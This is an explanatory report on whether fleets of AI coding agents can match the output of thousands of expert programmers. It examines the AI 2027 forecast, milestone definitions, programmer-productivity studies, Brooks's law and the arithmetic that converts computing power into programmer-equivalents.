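# Measuring whether AI coding systems can match the output of large numbers of expert programmers

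## The claim that AI equals thousands of programmers

A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps without a person directing each one. A company can run many agents at once, and since 2025 forecasters and AI executives have argued that enough of them together already do, or soon will do, the work of thousands of expert programmers. Whether they are right matters for the future of programming jobs and the speed of AI research. The claim is hard to check, partly because there is no agreed way to measure the work of even one programmer.

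*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) states the claim most clearly. The scenario, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional AI company named OpenBrain. By March 2027, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-3 and runs 200,000 copies of it in parallel. A copy is one running instance of a model, and a company can run as many as its computing power allows. *AI 2027* equates the 200,000 copies with "50,000 copies of the best human coder sped up by 30x". OpenBrain keeps its human engineers because they manage the teams of copies and still have better research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run and reading the results.

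Company leaders tend to speak less precisely. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on "a country of geniuses in a data center". That phrase doesn't specify a headcount, a speed or a particular job. The *AI 2027* sentence includes all three, so a reader can at least ask what would make it true.

Forecasters care about coding because they expect it to be the first part of AI research that AI takes over. Code gives quick feedback because a program either runs or crashes. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that research taste is harder to train because the results of a research decision take longer to arrive and there is less data to learn from. The "superhuman coder" milestone in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* therefore covers carrying out experiments, but not thinking of them or ranking them.

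Even in the scenario, 50,000 sped-up coders make algorithmic progress, the improvement of methods for building and training models, only four times as fast, because other parts of research become bottlenecks and each extra coder adds less than the one before. The authors call the fourfold figure an uncertain best guess. They attribute about half of past AI progress to greater computing power, which the coders do not supply, so overall progress only roughly doubles.

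### What a programmer does

Writing code is a smaller part of a programmer's job than outsiders tend to assume. Somebody has to decide what to build and design it before anyone writes the code. Programmers then test the code, review each other's work, release the program to users and maintain it for years as bugs turn up and the systems around it change.

*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked 484 Microsoft developers how many hours they had spent in the past week on each of sixteen activities identified through interviews. Coding took about 11% of their time, slightly less than meetings and other communication, at 12%. Debugging (finding and fixing faults) took about 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing other people's code 5%. They spent the rest on work such as security compliance, customer support tickets, documentation and mentoring. Only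 8% of the invited developers responded, and all worked at one company during a security drive, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere.

Other surveys give different numbers, mostly because they define "coding" differently. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites 16% from both a 2024 survey by the market researcher IDC and a 2025 survey by the software company Atlassian, and more than 60% when coding includes related work such as debugging and tidying up existing code. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reported spending 29% of their week writing code.

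The possible gain in output depends on how much of a programmer's work counts as coding. If an agent did all the coding instantly and nothing else about the job changed, a programmer who codes for 11% of the week would get through about 12% more work. If the agent took over 60% of the week, the same programmer would get through two and a half times as much. Agents already debug and write tests, so the smaller figure is too low as a ceiling. But "the best human coder" and "an expert programmer" are different standards, so a claim about the first does not automatically apply to the second.

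### What a coding agent does

A chatbot that writes code returns text, and a person has to run it to see whether it works. An agent also runs the code and checks whether it works. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this happens in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold, which is the software around the model (companies often call it a harness), combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools. It sends this text to the service that runs the model. The service converts the text into tokens, the numbered fragments that a model takes in and puts out, and converts the model's output tokens back into text. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. The scaffold carries out any tool request, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. This loop can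 repeat hundreds of times, and the turn ends when the model replies without requesting a tool.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a small example in which a user asks Claude Code, the company's agent, to fix failing tests. These tests are short pieces of code that run part of a program and check the result against the right answer. The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, searches for the files involved without the user having to name them, reads and edits those files, and runs the tests again to check the fix.

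Two features of this design matter when someone counts agents as workers, and the first is memory. A model can handle only a limited amount of text in one call, known as its context window. When a long job fills the window, the scaffold replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may get lost. Each new session starts with only the notes the scaffold has saved from previous ones, which is much less than a human colleague remembers after two years.

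A copy of a model also isn't necessarily the same as a worker. A scaffold can start subagents, which are more copies that each do part of the job in a separate context window and return a summary. A user can also run several independent sessions at once. In *AI 2027*, one "superhuman coder" is a scaffold running the equivalent of about eight copies, so there are fewer coders than copies.

Code written by a person or an AI normally enters a shared program through a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before accepting it. GitHub hosts much of the world's code, and its guide *About pull requests* describes the stages. The author works on a separate branch, a parallel version of the code, and saves changes in batches called commits. Opening the pull request starts automatic checks, usually including the tests. Colleagues then do a code review, reading the change line by line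 and asking for corrections. Once the reviewers are satisfied and the required checks pass, somebody merges the change into the main version. Many studies of programmers count commits and pull requests because both leave dated records.

### The person-month and the missing unit

Managers have traditionally sized software projects in person-months, one person working for one month. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's mainframe computers, made the classic criticism of this unit in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He argued that a project's cost varies with the number of people times the number of months, but its progress does not. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can split a task without talking to each other, as in picking cotton. Software work can seldom be split this way. Debugging happens in sequence, so adding more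 people may not shorten it at all, and new people need training. If every part of a job must be coordinated with every other part, *n* workers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that have to coordinate, which is six pairs for four workers and about 1.25 billion for 50,000.

Brooks's own project, OS/360, took probably 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. By simple division, the *AI 2027* workforce of 50,000 coders working at 30 times human speed would finish the job in about 29 hours. That estimate is worth very little because it assumes that no coder ever waits for another's work. Copies of one model may avoid some of the overhead Brooks described, because they don't need training in a programming language they can already use, but they still need to be given the plan in each new session.

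Brooks's rule of thumb gave coding only a sixth of a project's schedule, against a third for planning and half for testing, so a workforce that speeds up coding alone leaves most of the schedule unchanged. He also cited an experiment by Sackman, Erikson and Grant on experienced programmers, in which the best outperformed the worst by about ten to one. People who repeat the 50,000 figure often leave out how skilled the programmers are, though a fleet equal to 50,000 of the best coders could outperform one equal to 50,000 ordinary coders by a large factor.

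A person-month measures effort, but there is no agreed unit for output. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) traces the failed attempts to find one. Companies adopted lines of code because they are easy to count. The measure rewards padding and penalises languages that do more in fewer lines, but it survived because program size tracks effort closely enough to help predict costs. Commit counts don't measure code quality and leave out work such as design and review. National statisticians have a similar problem. They value the software that firms write for their own use by adding up what it cost to make, chiefly wages, so their method assigns almost no value to a program that an agent wrote at almost no cost.

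The newest candidate for measuring output is the number of tokens an engineer's agents use. At Meta, an employee built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to be the top token user. Agarwal and colleagues tested this measure by following 404 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, for five weeks in the summer of 2026. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to the next, commits rose by only about 10%. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users (the 90th percentile) used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users (the 10th). The study cannot establish how much output extra tokens produce, because the engineers chose how much to use the agents and commits are a rough measure of a week's work. Still, the results suggest that the amount of AI a company runs, such as "200,000 copies", is a poor guide to its output.

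### Where coding agents stand in December 2026

Engineers now commonly use agents. Of the 584 engineers in the JetBrains data, 406 used agents that the company meters, and they made 3.1 million agent calls in about six weeks. In a company survey, 89% of technical staff's evaluations of agents came from respondents who had also used the agent that week for something other than code, such as research or planning.

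Programmers' work has moved towards supervising AI. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed professional engineers over time, proposes the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting what the AI produces. According to *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), 82% of the engineers in that study reported spending less time writing code. Developers in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) described having AI do repetitive or well-structured work in the background while they did the parts that needed their attention.

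How much work developers hand over to agents is less clear. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that the developers it studied usually delegated only small, well-bounded tasks when working on large commercial systems. One of them put these tasks at "a few dozen seconds to a minute" of agent time. The paper dates from June 2026, and habits change quickly. A new model that arrived in July accounted for 45% of all agent use at JetBrains within two weeks.

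The broadest evidence on results comes from Chen and Stratton, who analysed 300 million work records from 718 firms and compared firms that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later. Agents raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less because review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This is the pattern Brooks would have predicted, and it is evidence against the view that ordinary companies already have thousands of extra programmers. It is weaker evidence against *AI 2027*, whose claim concerns a leading AI laboratory with a better model and far more computing power than these firms use.

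Judging the claim therefore takes several separate steps, and an error in an early one multiplies through the rest:

1. Define the claim, including which tasks it covers and which programmers are the yardstick.
2. Convert the number of running agents into a number of programmers, using their speed and the computing power they need.
3. Test agents on whole programs, both with an exact specification (a statement of what the program must do) and with the vague or scattered requirements that real projects have.
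4. Estimate how long skilled people would take over the same work.
5. Find out whether many agents together produce more than one agent does, and how much more.
6. Measure output and speed in companies that already use agents.
7. Forecast when agents will reach the level that the claim describes, if they have not reached it yet.

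## Defining the claim so that it can be tested

The claim that AI agents match a group of programmers could mean any of three things. Task coverage means that the agents can do every task the programmers do. Employer's choice means that a company forced to give up either its programmers or its agents would keep the agents. Equal output means that the agents finish as much work as the programmers in the same time.

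Farm machinery, an example from the blog Planned Obsolescence, shows that tools can greatly increase people's output without being able to replace them. Harvests would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers had to work like medieval peasants. But no farmer would keep the machines and dismiss the people, because tractors would harvest nothing on their own.

Let *H* be what a company's programmers produce in a month without AI, *A* what its agents produce alone, and *B* what people and agents produce together. Uplift, the factor by which AI raises the output of the people who use it, is *B*/*H*. The claim that agents match programmers is about *A*/*H*, and uplift can be large even when *A* is zero. Companies can measure uplift because their engineers already work with agents. They seldom learn *A*, because nobody gives a whole department's work to agents that might barely be able to do it.

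A reader of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast update objected that no speed-up of human coders, however large, shows that AI can work without them. One reply was that agents are taking over coding gradually, so a growing speed-up indicates how close they are to doing all of it. That holds if the human share of the work keeps shrinking to zero, but not if it levels off at a few per cent.

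Planned Obsolescence defines three thresholds for *A* as agents improve. *A* reaches "adequacy" when it first rises above zero, "parity" when it exceeds *H* (the employer's choice test), and "supremacy" when it exceeds *B*, so that adding people lowers output, as it now does in chess. Planned Obsolescence counts AI research as fully automated if firing all the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%. This requires *A* to exceed three quarters of *B*, which falls between parity and supremacy. Planned Obsolescence calls the 25% figure arbitrary, and says that the agents available at the time would probably have got stuck within weeks if they had replaced everyone.

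### The superhuman coder

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* counts an AI system as a superhuman coder if a company can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must also complete coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The tasks cover the coding involved in AI research, in any researcher's specialism, but not the choice of experiments.

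Speed here means how quickly an agent finishes a task, which is a stricter condition than how fast it writes or thinks. An agent that types 50 times as fast as a person but then waits an hour for a test to run does not finish 50 times as fast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's description of the AI it expects, in which millions of copies take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software may limit their speed.

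The forecast's one-line summary defines a superhuman coder by task coverage, as a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer does. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project restated the milestone as a very demanding form of equal output. The agents alone must be as productive as a company whose coders were all as skilled as its best one, with each working 30 times as fast and copied 30 times. Neither version requires research taste, although Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote the forecast, expected the first superhuman coder to have at least as much of it as the median researcher at a leading company.

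"Any coding task" is still open to dispute. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critic who had misread the milestones asked the forecasters to list some of the activities they meant. The forecast does contain something close to a list, in the form of steps that get harder:

1. The AI completes projects that take people about a month and change up to 10,000 lines in files totalling up to 20,000, with clear instructions and tests supplied.
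2. It does the same in programs of more than 500,000 lines.
3. It manages without the tests, from only a vague description of what the project should deliver.
4. It handles several programs that have to work together.
5. It works on the actual projects of a leading AI company.
6. It does all this at the required cost and speed.

An agent's success on a benchmark with clear instructions and supplied tests is some evidence that it can do the first two steps, but little evidence that it can do the others.

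### The automated coder

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project changed its main coding milestone. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes an automated coder as an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. A footnote makes this a test of equal output, although the description alone sounds like task coverage. If a present-day AI company removed all its human coders and let the AI use 5% of the computing supply, work would have to go as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. Because the test uses the present-day company, the target doesn't rise as the company hires more people or gives them better tools.

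AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described the milestone as an employer's choice, in which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, the AI Futures Project kept that wording and added that the AIs alone can do "the full spectrum of tasks". If the company cares only about how much coding gets done, the footnote and the employer's choice agree, because both compare *A* with *H*. A real employer would also consider wages, legal responsibility and the risk of having nobody left who understands the code.

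The stated reason for preferring the automated coder to the older superhuman coder milestone is its "weaker efficiency requirement". Automated coders have to match the output of the existing staff, whereas superhuman coders would have to produce hundreds of times as much. Lifland later called the superhuman coder milestone "similar but somewhat stronger". The automated coder milestone also leaves out research taste, which the model tracks separately and which has its own milestone, the superhuman AI researcher.

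The change matters to anyone asking whether AI can match thousands of programmers. Suppose a company with 2,000 software engineers reaches the automated coder milestone. Its agents then do at least the work those 2,000 people would do without AI, but they may not do the work of 50,000 of the best engineers.

### Which programmers to compare with

The speed required of the superhuman coder is defined relative to the company's best engineer, while the automated coder only has to match the existing staff. Leading AI companies compete for exceptional people, so the best engineer is a sensible comparison for a claim about AI research. The typical programmer is more relevant to a claim about jobs in general, and is far easier to recruit for a test. Familiarity with the code also matters, because someone who has maintained a program for years will fix it faster than an equally skilled outsider.

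The choice changes the answer more if programmers differ widely. The best-known evidence is an experiment that Brooks cited. In *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), Sackman, Erikson and Grant compared debugging by programmers with and without direct access to a computer. Direct access was faster, but they thought the "striking individual differences" were perhaps the most important practical finding. Cantara's *productivity factor is 5-10 fold among developers* puts the gaps between best and worst at about 20 to 1 in initial coding time, over 25 to 1 in debugging time and 10 to 1 in how fast the finished programs ran. Experience did not predict who did well.

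Lampson (1967), responding to an earlier paper on the experiment, soon objected that Grant and Sackman had not considered what their figures meant. The experiment involved only a dozen programmers, who differed in working conditions and programming languages as well as skill. *Programmer variability* lists later authors who misinterpreted the results, including one who reported differences of 25 or 30 to 1 between programmers. It also cites Weinberg's objection that the experimenters checked whether each program passed its test cases but ignored other aspects of its quality.

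Comparing the best programmers with the worst also exaggerates the gap between the best and the typical, which is what matters here. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) reanalyses data from Lutz Prechelt. Programmers using Java took between 3.8 and 63 hours, a ratio of 17, but the ratio of the 75th percentile (18.5 hours) to the 25th (7.25 hours) was only 2.55. The ratio of the 90th percentile to the 50th was 3.7, and the paper concludes from this that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones.

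That conclusion looks doubtful, because the percentiles seem to rank hours taken. If so, the 3.7 measures how much longer slow programmers took than the middle one. The middle programmer took between 7.25 and 18.5 hours, so the fastest was between about two and five times as fast. That range includes four, but the figures don't establish it.

The same programmer's performance also varies from task to task. *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) cites a small study by Curtis in which the time a developer took to fix defects differed greatly between tasks. The best engineer may therefore be a different person on each task, and an AI that has to beat the best result every time is held to a standard that no single engineer could meet.

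If the best programmers produce four times as much as typical ones, a fleet that matches the output of 10,000 typical programmers matches that of 2,500 of the best. If they produce ten times as much, it matches that of 1,000.

Lifland's estimates for *AI 2027* are sensitive in the same way. They use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months if the times came from the best humans doing real work with strong incentives. The figure was ten years on an extension of the benchmark run by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, with people timed in METR's usual way. Part of that twentyfold gap comes from the tasks, and both estimates have very wide ranges. But the choice of people also matters. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* points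 out that the benchmark compares AI with "competent" humans, which could make AI look closer to the milestone than it is.

### What else a definition has to fix

The automated coder test doesn't let the human coders use AI. This keeps the standard fixed, but fewer and fewer programmers work without AI, so researchers have to estimate what programmers would do without it. Epoch AI, a research group, takes changes that engineers made with AI and asks language models how long an experienced engineer would need to make them without it. Epoch treats the answers as only an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently. If the programmers may use AI, the comparison is between *A* and *B*, and the agents win only when people add nothing. That test is much harder for the agents, but closer to the decision an employer faces today.

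The choice of tasks can shift the result even more than the choice of people. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's. The same agents' time horizon could therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60 depending on the tasks chosen. A definition also has to state what share of the tasks the agents must do. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a threshold of 99%. This prevents one odd task from determining the date, but the remaining 1% may delay all the other work.

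Quality is harder to define. Weinberg's complaint about the 1968 experiment applies equally to agents, because a program can pass its tests and still be slow, insecure or impossible to maintain. Requiring an experienced reviewer to accept the code is a better standard for real work, but it is slower and more expensive, and reviewers disagree with each other.

A fair count also has to include the hours people spend managing agents, or researchers have to state that they left those hours out. The reader who questioned the AI Futures Project's use of uplift distinguished between a programmer who plans a component and hands it to an agent, and a manager who asks for a result and leaves the planning to the agent. Both might report that "AI wrote the code", even though the programmer did the planning in the first case and the agent did it in the second.

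Without a limit on cost, a company could run thousands of attempts at each task and keep the best. The AI Futures Project prevents this by capping use at 5% of a leading laboratory's computers. Its model allows only 1% for research taste, because people currently spend more labour on coding than on choosing experiments. A share of a laboratory's computers is of little use as a measure to an ordinary firm, which would do better to compare the price of each finished task with a programmer's wages.

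A deadline involves both the date by which agents must reach the standard and how long they must maintain it. If unsupervised agents would take weeks to get stuck, as Planned Obsolescence predicted, a three-day trial would miss the problem.

### How prediction questions have worded it

People who bet on a milestone have a reason to argue about its wording, so prediction sites contain a useful record of disputes over definitions. On Manifold, users bet on one another's questions, and the person who wrote a question usually decides the answer.

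Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans*, a question about coding skill with a deadline of January 2027, at first considered only individual tasks. The answer would be no if a person could do even one economically valuable coding task that AI could not, and one unsolved problem in a legitimate benchmark would count as evidence. In April 2025, after a trader commented that coding involves more than individual tasks, the author changed the standard to replacing any human developer in all their technical work, including designing and monitoring systems, but exempted work specific to AI research. The *AI 2027* definition covers exactly that work, so the question no longer tests the forecast cited in its title.

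Another question, Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?*, listed what a new graduate does: make edits, write tests, submit pull requests and discuss requirements with managers. But its author understood the question as whether an employer would be "indifferent between an AI and a new entry level coder", which the criteria did not state. The author answered no in January 2026, explaining that it wasn't useful to give Claude Code a junior developer's workload and then just review the results. A trader protested that agents already met the written criteria.

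The Manifold market *Will the first AI model that saturates Humanity's Last Exam be employable* concerns engineering jobs. Its author, who worked at ZeroPath, asked whether it would be cost-effective to replace one of the company's engineers with the AI, or to do the same work with fewer people. The author first defined "fewer" as 60% of the team, then changed it to 80% after a trader objected. A team that becomes 25% more productive can do the same work with 80% of its people, so the second definition can be met without any agent working alone. Another trader pointed out that a car would count as a software engineer by this standard, because it saves a team of eight at least eight hours a day compared with walking or taking the bus to work.

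Some question writers defined ordinary words only when traders asked. In Manifold's *Could most developers stop coding in 24 months?*, "could" came to mean that developers would be more effective if they stopped writing code completely. Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #9* asks when companies will stop hiring people for the core work of software engineering, and counts the milestone as reached even if every engineer keeps a job as an "AI manager". The company in *AI 2027*, which keeps its engineers to manage AIs, would qualify.

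A precisely worded question can avoid these disputes by covering something narrower. A 2021 question on the forecasting site Metaculus still has the phrase "competent programmers" in its web address, but it asks only when an AI will solve more than 80% of programming contest problems on the first try. Manifold's *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* required a rating above 3,985, the top human score on a programming contest site at the end of 2024. Anyone can check such a number, but it is weak evidence of whether the AI could maintain a large program.

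### A system that does 95% of the work

Suppose a company runs one AI agent per engineer. Measured in hours of human work, the AI does 95% of the company's coding tasks 50 times as fast as the engineers and always fails at the other 5%.

The system isn't a superhuman coder, even though the simple average of its speeds is 47.5 times human speed, because it lacks task coverage. A superhuman coder has to be able to do any coding task that the best engineer does, and this system never finishes some of them.

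The employer's choice depends on what the missing tasks are. If they are separate projects, such as upkeep of an old internal tool, the company can drop them and still get far more done with the agents than with the people. If every project needs some of the missing work, the agents can't finish any project on their own. The automated coder test has a loophole, because it removes the software engineers but leaves the researchers. If the researchers can do the missing 5%, the company might still choose the agents.

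When people stay to do the work that agents leave undone, the gain follows Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits the whole. A job that used to take 100 hours now takes 5 hours of human work and 1.9 hours of agent work, so it finishes about 14.5 times as fast. If the engineers work on other projects while the agents run, and the company adds agents as needed, total output could rise to as much as 20 times its earlier level, however fast the agents are. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* applies the same rule to AI research, where the gain is limited to 100 times if 1% of the work is unaided, but notes that choosing better experiments could partly make up for this.

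| Test | The company can drop the missing 5% | Every project needs the missing 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Task coverage | Fails | Fails |
| Superhuman coder | Fails | Fails |
| Automated coder, with nobody left to fill the gap | Passes | Fails |
| Less than 25% slower without technical staff | Passes | Fails |
| Equal output, agents alone | Passes | Fails |
| Equal output, people doing the rest | Passes | Passes, at about 14 to 20 times the old output |

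If the company had 1,000 engineers, the bottom right-hand result would let it truthfully announce that it has the output of at least 14,000 programmers, even though it would still need its engineers.

The example also does not specify which engineer the system is 50 times as fast as. If it is the typical engineer, and the best engineer is four times as fast as the typical one, the system is only 12.5 times as fast as the best. It would then fall short of the superhuman coder's speed requirement even on the tasks it can do.

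## Converting running agents into a number of programmers

Forecasters use a company's chips to estimate how many programmers its running agents are worth, because nobody can count this directly. They estimate how much computing power goes to agents and how much one copy of the model needs, then divide the first by the second to get the number of copies. They then adjust for how fast a copy works compared with a person, and for how many copies have to work together, or fail, for each finished task. The result is in programmer-equivalents, the number of skilled programmers who would produce the same output in the same time without AI.

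*AI 2027* is a good example because it gives most of the inputs behind its claim that 200,000 copies of an AI agent equal 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times.

### From computing power to copies

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Dean expects the leading AI company to have about 7 million H100-equivalents in early 2027 and to use 6% of them, roughly 400,000, to run AI that does research. The share stays at 6% because extra AI workers would take chips away from the experiments they are meant to run. Dean assumes the company will have its own chip for running models, equivalent to 100 H100s, so about 4,000 of these chips would supply the 400,000 H100-equivalents.

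The number of copies then depends mostly on memory. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the copy's cache, which holds the text so far in processed form. Many copies can share one set of parameters, but each needs its own cache. Dean's model has 10 trillion parameters, which fill 5 terabytes at half a byte each. The chip holds 17.8 terabytes, and Dean sets aside 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, so 11 terabytes remain for caches after the parameters are stored. Dean estimates that this is enough for 440 copies, each with 20,000 tokens of text and a 25-gigabyte cache.

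The chip can read 720 terabytes a second. With 440 copies running, it reads 16 terabytes for each round of tokens, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second. To get faster copies, the company can spread one set of parameters over several chips, which read at the same time, and let fewer copies share it. If *k* chips hold one set of parameters and *b* copies share it, each copy's speed in tokens per second is:

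720*k* / (5 + 0.025*b*)

| Chips per set of parameters | Copies sharing it | Copies on 4,000 chips | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 1,760,000 | 45 | 79 million |
| 4 | 300 | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
| 6 | 300 | 200,000 | 346 | 69 million |
| 10 | 10 | 4,000 | 1,350 | 5 million |

The first and last rows are Dean's two extremes, scaled up to 4,000 chips. Dean expects a company to settle between them, with about 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, or around 20 times human thinking speed. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed. The two forecasts give the same total amount of thinking, since 300,000 × 20 and 200,000 × 30 both equal 6 million. The middle rows show arrangements that would produce each forecast.

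The arithmetic is consistent, but some of the inputs are doubtful. Dean assumes a model with 250 layers, each 50,000 numbers wide. The standard formula for such a model gives a cache of 250 gigabytes per copy, ten times Dean's figure of 25 gigabytes. Developers can compress the cache, so Dean's figure is possible, but it depends on a tenfold compression that the supplement doesn't mention.

Dean also counts only the work of producing tokens. Coding agents spend much of their time reading files and test results, and the chip's computing speed is usually the limit at that stage. To estimate how many tokens existing chips can serve, Epoch AI calculates both the computing time and the memory time and uses whichever is longer.

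Dean made a rough guess at the model's size by scaling up from GPT-4, assuming the new model would take about 1,000 times as much computing power to train. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in late 2025, used 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token. Dean's figure of 10 trillion is at least 33 times as large. If a model as small as GPT-5 could do the work, the same chips could run far more copies.

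Dean's forecast of the leading company's total computing power looks reasonable so far. Dean forecast an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 4 million in 2026, and Epoch AI estimated from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company had about 1.7 million. Dean may have underestimated the growth of computing power worldwide, which the forecast assumed would be 2.25 times a year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

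### From 200,000 copies to 50,000 coders

Kokotajlo and colleagues treat about eight copies as equivalent to one superhuman coder, so 200,000 copies would equal 25,000 coders, half the number in the scenario. A footnote refers readers to Dean's supplement for the justification, but the supplement's section on research automation covers only the number of copies and how fast they think. It doesn't convert copies into coders, so it doesn't explain the difference.

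Perhaps the authors thought that each eight-copy scaffold would do the work of two of the best coders, or that four copies would be enough to match one coder, but they state neither. Longer working hours don't explain the factor of two, because an agent that never stops works 168 hours a week to a person's 40, which is a factor of 4.2. The 50,000 figure is best read as a judgement.

The missing factor of two could determine whether OpenBrain has superhuman coders. OpenBrain could run about 21,000 eight-copy scaffolds on the 5% of its computing power that the definition allows. The definition requires 30 per research engineer, so this is enough for up to about 700 research engineers, or about 1,400 if the larger figure is right. The scenario compares OpenBrain a year earlier to a fast-growing company of 3,000 people, so its number of research engineers could plausibly be between 700 and 1,400.

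The phrase "30 times" also changes meaning. In the footnote it refers to how fast each copy thinks, but in the definition of a superhuman coder it refers to how fast an agent finishes tasks.

### Speed and headcount

Thirty programmers and one programmer working 30 times as fast put in the same amount of work, but the fast programmer can finish some jobs sooner. The fast programmer could do the jobs of the other 30 one after another and finish when they would. The 30 can't always do the fast programmer's job in the same time, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones, as Brooks observed of debugging.

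*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

Forecasters often use a power law to convert between the number of workers and their speed. Multiplying the number of workers by *N* has the same effect as multiplying everybody's speed by *N*^λ, where λ (lambda) is less than 1. The AI Futures Model uses a λ of 0.5, so a team four times as large is equivalent to the original team working at twice the speed. Conversely, a team working *s* times as fast is equivalent to a team *s*^(1/λ) times as large. With a λ of 0.5, coders working at 30 times normal speed are equivalent to 900 times as many coders at normal speed.

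The *AI 2027* claim can therefore mean either 1.5 million of the best coders, by a simple product (50,000 × 30), or 45 million, by the square-root rule (50,000 × 900). For the superhuman coder, a company with 1,000 research engineers would need 30,000 agents working at 30 times the speed of its best engineer. Those agents would be worth 900,000 engineers of that caliber by the simple product and 27 million by the square-root rule.

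| λ | Workers that a 30-fold speed-up is worth | 50,000 coders at 30 times speed | 30,000 superhuman coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simple product) | 30 | 1.5 million | 900,000 |
| 0.7 | 129 | 6.4 million | 3.9 million |
| 0.5 (square root) | 900 | 45 million | 27 million |
| 0.4 | 4,930 | 246 million | 148 million |

When extra programmers add less, it takes more of them to make up for a lack of speed. The 45 million figure therefore depends on the assumption that most of those programmers would add very little.

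The claim looks smaller when the same rule is used to express it as a speed-up. Having 30 times as many agents is worth a speed-up of √30, or about 5.5. Each agent also works 30 times as fast, so the superhuman coders match a human team of the original size sped up 164 times, if everyone on that team were as good as the best engineer. Simply multiplying 30 by 30 would give a 900-fold speed-up. A company could truthfully describe the same agents as a 164-fold speed-up or as a 27,000-fold increase in staff.

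The choice of rule also affects how a company should use its chips. Under the simple product, Dean's 300,000 copies at 20 times human speed are worth the same as 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed. Under the square-root rule, the smaller, faster group is worth one and a half times as much.

One reason to doubt any fixed exponent is that, under a power law, doubling the workforce always helps by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. Trammell finds this implausible and argues that the tools available at a given time limit how much research effort anyone can use at once. If that applies to coding, there may be no number of ordinary-speed people who could match 50,000 coders working at 30 times the speed, in which case the 45 million figure has no real meaning.

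The right exponent may also be different for AI. Copies of a model can start with the same knowledge of a project and share code and experiment logs without any training period, which should make large groups of them easier to coordinate than large groups of people. But copies also tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Experiments could measure the exponent directly by giving the same problem to increasingly large teams of agents.

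### How many AI workers real chips could run

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

The estimate starts from the number of tokens OpenAI's models produced. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough to produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch multiplied about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by an assumed 4,000 tokens each and added some tokens for business customers, which gave around 20 trillion a day. Its central estimate was 19 trillion a day.

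Epoch then used two methods to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which implies 80 million workers. The second uses METR's timed software tasks. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a day's work, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. The 7 million figure is a compromise between the two methods.

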